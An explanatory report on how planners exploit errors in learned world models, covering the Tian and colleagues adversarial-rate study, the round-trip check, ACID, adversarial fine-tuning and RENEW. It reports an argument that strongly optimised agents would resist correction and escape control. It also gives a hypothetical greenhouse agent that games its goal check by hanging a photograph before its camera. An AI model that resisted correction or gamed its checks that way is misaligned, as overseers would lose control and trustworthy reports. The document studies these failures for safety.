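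Having many sources of error doesn't by itself make very large errors common. If the errors are small, independent and added together, their total tends towards a normal distribution, and in the simplest normal case more selection keeps improving the true outcome. The case for expecting the failure is stronger when an agent can seek out one omitted attribute and sacrifice it, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Which description fits a particular system is an empirical question. In limited tests, Kwa and colleagues and Gui and colleagues found few signs of the harmful case in the reward models they examined.

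The paper also argues for caution because a mistake could be permanent. It argues that instrumental convergence would lead strongly optimised agents to resist correction, and that people could never regain control if these agents became too capable to contain. A modest probability of that outcome could justify a limit even if harm were not the default. But this reasoning depends on claims about how agents behave that don't follow from Goodhart's law, and the paper cites critics who dispute them.

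It is also unclear where to set the limit. The paper suggests stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's size so that further optimisation is impossible. But it argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so nobody can tell how large the margin is. Karwowski and colleagues could calculate a stopping point only because they assumed a known limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Without such information, developers might stop a system that would have kept improving, or let one continue after it has become dangerous.

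## Whether longer planning makes plans worse, and whether the agent can tell

The theorems show that an imperfect world model can mislead a planner, but not how often this happens. Researchers have tested this by letting planners search learned models and then carrying out the plans. Longer planning can mean looking more steps ahead, which gives the model's errors more time to build up, as the formula for the safe horizon reflects. It can also mean spending more rounds improving a plan of fixed length, which gives the planner more chances to find a plan whose predicted outcome is better than its real one.

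### Early evidence

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, showed how a plan can fail after many rounds of optimisation. One of their tasks was to raise the output of a simulated chemical reactor from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour by setting three valves. They trained a world model on about half a million steps of operation under a conventional controller, then optimised a 30-hour plan over 10,000 rounds. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly. In the simulated plant, the pressure rose above its limit and the measurements were far from the model's predictions.

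As a single search for a plan for a simulated running robot with six joints went on, the plan's predicted reward stayed high while its true reward fell. The effect was clearest with a gradient-based planner, which repeatedly adjusts the whole plan in the direction that raises its predicted reward fastest, and weaker with the cross-entropy method, which samples plans at random. It didn't appear in the simple task of swinging up a pole on a cart, where the model was already accurate.

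Their remedy was a second network, a *denoising autoencoder*, which learns to remove added noise from recorded stretches of states and actions. It tends to make large corrections to stretches that are unlike the recordings, so the planner maximises

G − α · Σ ‖g(x) − x‖²

Here G is the predicted total reward, x is a short stretch of the plan, g(x) is the network's corrected version of x, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the gradient-based planner failed completely on the running robot, even though its world model was an ensemble. With the penalty, it averaged 12,796. The cross-entropy method averaged 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it. But agents that used the penalty while learning from scratch stopped improving after about ten episodes, probably because the penalty discouraged them from trying anything new.

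*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem of looking too far ahead with a method called MBPO, which starts many short simulated runs from states the agent has really visited. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake at each step, 95 per cent of its five-step runs will be free of serious mistakes, compared with 78 per cent of its 25-step runs. The paper reported that short runs worked on tasks with horizons long enough to make other model-based methods fail entirely. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training updates often use 5 to 20 times as many simulated steps as real ones, but the real steps remain essential for limiting the effect of model errors.

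*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adjusts the length of simulated runs according to where the model seems reliable. But shorter runs are not always better. Short runs leave some value estimates uncorrected, which causes the edge-of-reach problem described by Sims and colleagues, and Ni and colleagues got good results with runs of up to 512 steps.

### How the cross-entropy method searches

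Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, made a much more systematic study of extra rounds. They used three world models that other researchers had released: DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. All three predict latent states, which are lists of numbers that an encoder computes from camera images. Each problem consists of a starting situation and an image of the goal. The cost of a plan a is

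ĉ(a) = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

where ẑ_H is the predicted final state and z_g is the encoded goal image. A lower cost means a better score. The cross-entropy method (CEM) looks for a plan with a low cost as follows:

1. It samples 300 plans from a normal distribution over sequences of actions. In the main experiments, each plan contains 25 actions in five blocks.
2. It runs every plan through the world model and calculates its cost.
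3. It keeps the 30 plans with the lowest costs.
4. It changes the distribution's mean and spread to match those 30 plans.
5. It repeats these steps for 30 rounds and returns the mean of the final distribution as its plan.

This procedure can quickly leave the range of the training data. Suppose the greenhouse agent uses it to choose a single temperature, and its model predicts that growth always increases with temperature. The first samples have a mean of 22 degrees and a standard deviation of 5, so only about one in 18 is above 30 degrees, the highest temperature in the records. The top tenth average 30.8 degrees, which becomes the mean for the second round. The third round has a mean of 34.4 degrees, and practically every sample in it is outside the recorded range. The search settles at about 37 degrees.

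Tian and colleagues also tested MPPI, another common planner, which averages sampled plans and gives more weight to those with lower costs.

### Success after every round

After each round, Tian and colleagues ran the current plan from the starting state. On Wall, a task where the agent must pass through a door between two rooms, DINO-WM with CEM solved 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the usual 30 rounds, but the true cost, calculated from the image the agent actually reached, rose after round 11.

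They counted the problems that at least one round's plan solved, then worked out what share of them the final plan failed. They call this share the planner's *adversarial rate*, by analogy with adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool an image classifier. (There is no opposing agent, so this is not adversarial Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.)

| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved in some round |
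|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
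| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

With longer searching, seven of the thirteen combinations lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost 8 per cent or less. All of these tasks are small simulations, such as moving an agent between two rooms or moving a cube with a robot arm.

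The adversarial rate overstates how many problems a shorter search would save, because it counts every problem that any of the planner's 30 plans solved and the final plan did not. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some point, but no single round solved more than about 83. The final plans solved 58, so stopping every search at the best round would have saved about 25 problems instead of 64. The same calculation for CEM on Cube gives about 9 problems instead of 25.

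A round can also look best by luck. When Tian and colleagues chose the stopping round on separate problems, success was 56 per cent on Wall, compared with 39 per cent for the full search, and 68 per cent on Cube, compared with 64 per cent. Early stopping made no difference on TwoRoom.

Searching more widely had a different effect from searching for longer. With 900 samples per round instead of 300, success after 30 rounds was 45 per cent on Wall, 59 per cent on Cube and 76 per cent on TwoRoom, none of which was a significant improvement.

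### Faulty labels on the Wall task

Much of the failure on Wall came from a mistake in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. DINO-WM learned both rates and predicted only half the true change in the agent's position for each action. CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

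Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further. This raised success with CEM from 39 to 82 per cent and cut the adversarial rate from 52 to 5 per cent. In a test on 50 problems, the same amount of extra training on the original labels gave a success rate of only 42 per cent.

The most dramatic result is therefore weak evidence about models trained on sound data. Four of the seven worst combinations involve Wall, and the correction experiment covered only one of those four. The other three involve Cube and Reacher, where the study found no such fault. Reacher, a task with a jointed arm, had an adversarial rate of 47 per cent.

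The model's error on held-out data was normal despite this fault, so an ordinary accuracy test may reveal little. *AD-WM* (2026) gives a more extreme example. If each action changes the state only slightly, a model that always predicts no change has a small average error. But it gives every plan the same score, so it cannot help choose between them.

### Whether the predictions reveal a failure

If the agent could recognise bad plans, it could reject them. For the problems that CEM had solved, Tian and colleagues tried to distinguish the later plans that failed from those that still succeeded. For each score, the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen failing plan scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

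| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the final predicted state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of planned actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The predictions gave almost no sign of which plans would fail. The search had selected every plan, working or failing, because its predicted future ended near the goal. The predicted endings also looked realistic. For 95 per cent of the failing plans on Cube, and all but one on Wall, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be.

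The planned actions were slightly more informative on Wall, where the failing plans used unusually large actions. The researchers therefore limited every sampled action to the range in the training data. On Wall, the limit raised success from 39 to 52 per cent and lowered the adversarial rate from 52 to 37 per cent. On TwoRoom, the adversarial rate fell from 7 to 1 per cent, but success also fell, from 77 to 70 per cent.

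On Cube, the adversarial rate stayed at 16 per cent and success dropped from 64 to 61 per cent. Only 3 per cent of the planned actions had been outside the range, so the problem was mainly how the plans combined ordinary actions. Similarly, a greenhouse agent could choose a temperature and an amount of water that each appear in its records, but never together.

*Self-Improving World Models via Asymmetric Forward-Inverse Consistency* gives more reason for optimism about finding errors. It argues that predicting a state is often harder than checking whether the state is plausible and whether the given actions could lead to it. The failing plans on Wall and Cube mostly passed tests of plausibility, so the remaining check is whether their actions could lead to the predicted states.

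### Inferring the actions from the predicted states

*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) builds such a check into the planner's cost function. It trains an *inverse dynamics model* on real recordings to infer the action taken between two consecutive states. During planning, this model infers an action from each predicted change of state, and the planner adds a penalty that grows with the difference between the inferred and planned actions.

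This raised success rates by 4 to 14 percentage points on Cube, Reacher and PushT with LeWM and another latent model, PLDM. The rates are all multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests 50 attempts per task, so the smallest gains may be only two more successes. On Reacher, planning with 30 samples per round and the extra cost term did better than planning with 300 samples and the original cost. *ACID* acknowledges that the method depends on two consecutive observations being enough to identify the action between them.

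This condition fails for the models that Tian and colleagues studied, because they predict one state for each block of five actions. Moving by 3, 0, 3, 0 and 4 units can lead to the same place as moving by 2 units five times. On TwoRoom, a network given only the states before and after a block could infer the sum of the block's actions almost perfectly, but it inferred the individual actions no better than a constant guess.

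Their *round-trip check* therefore compares only the sums. For a plan with H blocks, it calculates

r(a) = (1/H) · Σ_t ‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_t₊₁) − s(a_t)‖²

where s(a_t) is the sum of the planned actions in block t, and g(ẑ_t, ẑ_t₊₁) is the sum that the network infers from the predicted states before and after the block. The planner then minimises

ĉ(a) + λ · r(a), with λ = β · σ(ĉ)/σ(r)

Here σ(ĉ) and σ(r) are the standard deviations of the two quantities across the plans sampled in that round. Their ratio keeps the check's influence steady when the scales of the quantities change, and β sets how strong that influence is.

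Suppose a plan that works has a predicted cost of 5 and a mismatch r of 1, while a plan that fails has a predicted cost of 2 and a mismatch of 4. The planner chooses the working plan if λ is greater than 1. The check only has to put failing plans at a large enough disadvantage in the planner's ranking, so it doesn't have to identify every one.

The table compares CEM alone, CEM with a version of the round-trip check that infers individual actions, as ACID does, and CEM with the round-trip check itself. Replanning means the agent can observe the result of its actions and make a new plan.

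| | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom | Wall, replanning | Cube, replanning | TwoRoom, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM alone | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| With individual actions | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| With the round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Without replanning, the check nearly doubled success on Wall and reduced the adversarial rate from 52 to 10 per cent. It added only 0.2 per cent to planning time on Wall and 3.1 per cent on Cube. With MPPI and JEPA-WM, success on Wall rose from 56 to 94 per cent. The comparison with ACID is not exact, because the researchers used their own, simpler network to infer the individual actions.

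The check also did better on Wall than a penalty on ensemble disagreement, which reached 61 per cent. If the ensemble's members all learned from the same faulty labels, they may have shared the error that CEM exploited.

To see why the check helped, Tian and colleagues carried out 50 of the plans sampled in a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. After 10 rounds of ordinary CEM on Wall, 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost on average. After 20 rounds, the share had fallen to 44 per cent, but with the check it was still 80 per cent. In the simplest case with normally distributed errors, this share stays the same however many plans the agent compares, so CEM alone did worse than that case. But even at 44 per cent, plans with lower predicted costs would still have lower true costs on average, so the drop doesn't fully explain why success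 fell.

### When the check does not help

The round-trip check raised success in all seven combinations with high adversarial rates, although on Reacher the rise was only from 37 to 41 per cent. Searching had done little damage in the other six combinations, and the check lowered success in five of them. The largest drop was from 67 to 52 per cent, for JEPA-WM on PushT.

Tian and colleagues recommend measuring a planner's adversarial rate on about 50 problems before deciding whether to use the check. With 30 rounds per problem, that means carrying out 1,500 plans, many of which will fail. This is easy in a simulator but could be expensive or dangerous with a real robot. Ha and Schmidhuber likewise needed scores from the real game to choose their temperature setting.

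A longer search may also find weaknesses in the check. When the planner ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, success with the check fell from 76 to 65 per cent on Wall, fell slightly on TwoRoom and rose slightly on Cube. Planning with the check still did much better than CEM alone, but the drop on Wall is a reason to doubt that the check would withstand unlimited search.

Being able to infer actions from states also does not guarantee good planning. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) compared two ways of training an encoder to preserve information about actions. Both made actions about equally easy to infer from the change in state, but one led to lower planning success on PushT.

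### The effect of replanning

Many robots carry out only part of a plan before they look again and replan. With replanning, CEM alone solved 88 per cent of the Wall problems, almost as many as it solved with the round-trip check. An agent that sees it has ended up on the wrong side of the wall can try again.

However, the standard procedure on Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans begin to get worse, so the Wall result does not test long searches. With replanning, the check still raised success on Cube from 70 to 81 per cent, so new observations did not make it redundant.

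Boney and colleagues found that replanning could make the exploitation of model errors worse. Their planner began each search from the previous solution, so it effectively spent more rounds of search on every action. New observations correct the agent's knowledge of where it is, but the model still has the same errors, which the next search can exploit. Replanning also can't undo permanent damage from earlier actions.

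### Repairing the world model

Other researchers change the world model instead of the planner's cost. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between a plan's true cost and its predicted cost. On PointMaze, this difference grew during gradient-based planning but was practically zero with CEM. Tian and colleagues likewise found an adversarial rate of zero for CEM on PointMaze, but their results on Wall show that CEM is not safe in general.

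Agrawal and colleagues tried two repairs. The first runs the planner's plans in the real simulator, adds the results to the training data and retrains the model. The second, *adversarial fine-tuning*, makes small changes to recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict the original next state from the altered versions. This makes the predicted cost vary more smoothly as the actions change, so the planner has fewer misleading low points to get stuck in.

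| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, retrained on real outcomes | Gradient planner, adversarial fine-tuning | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

Retraining on real outcomes didn't close the gap, even though the new data included the kinds of plans the model had misjudged. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that more data and computing power alone will not make gradient-based planning work. That seems too strong, because the experiment added at most 6,000 runs per task and the extra data raised success on PointMaze by 20 points. Still, adversarial fine-tuning helped on every task and needed no simulator. All of these figures come from tests with frequent replanning on 50 problems per task, so they don't show how plans change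 during one long search.

Several methods from 2026 train the world model to predict the effects of different actions more reliably. *FICReg* uses a fixed inverse dynamics model to evaluate the world model's predictions during training. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the model to compare what happened with what would have happened under other actions, and reports much smaller planning errors in the real environment.

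### Asking people which prediction is realistic

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing a world model with human judgements. A person compares two simulated stretches of behaviour and chooses the more physically realistic one. The question must be about realism, because a person who was asked which stretch shows better task performance might choose one where the agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall.

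The model learns to make the preferred stretch more probable. If ℓ(x) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to stretch x, the chance of preferring x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ(y) − ℓ(x)))

Suppose the model gives a walk through a wall three times the probability of a walk around it. The correct answer, the walk around, then has a probability of only 1/4, and training raises it. Most of RENEW's questions are about situations where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ.

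In simulated mazes of 5 by 5 squares, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 83.8 to 96.5 per cent. The share was 89.7 per cent when the questions were spread evenly. In mazes of 20 by 20 squares, accuracy rose from 87.9 to 94.9 per cent. Results were mixed on two tasks with continuous movement, where spreading the questions evenly sometimes worked better.

The evidence for this approach is still preliminary. A program that knew the true rules answered all the questions, so the experiments don't show how well people would do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction accuracy but did not test whether planners stopped exploiting the repaired models. A model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to become about as accurate as one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

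People who see only the predicted images might also miss the kind of error that CEM exploited on Wall. The images could show an agent moving normally through a door even though the model was wrong about how large an action that movement required. If every model in the ensemble made the same mistake, RENEW would be unlikely to query people about it.

### Which error these experiments measure

In all the tests with goal images, the planner's score is the distance between the predicted state and an encoded picture of the goal. Tian and colleagues measured this distance for both the predicted and the real outcome, so the difference between the two distances is prediction error. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* makes the same comparison and notes that it tests only whether predictions are consistent with outcomes in the model's own latent space. The comparison doesn't show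 whether a small distance means that the agent has completed the physical task, which is a question of proxy error.

Proxy error is possible in these tasks. In the PushT example, the cost was low in a region that did not correspond to the right position. But a picture of the exact goal is much less prone to this error than a proxy for something like a good harvest or a satisfied user. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often longer planning would exploit a bad proxy.

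The round-trip check wouldn't catch that failure either. If the greenhouse agent plans to hang a photograph in front of its camera and its world model correctly predicts what the camera will show, the actions inferred from that prediction can match the planned ones, so the plan can pass the check.
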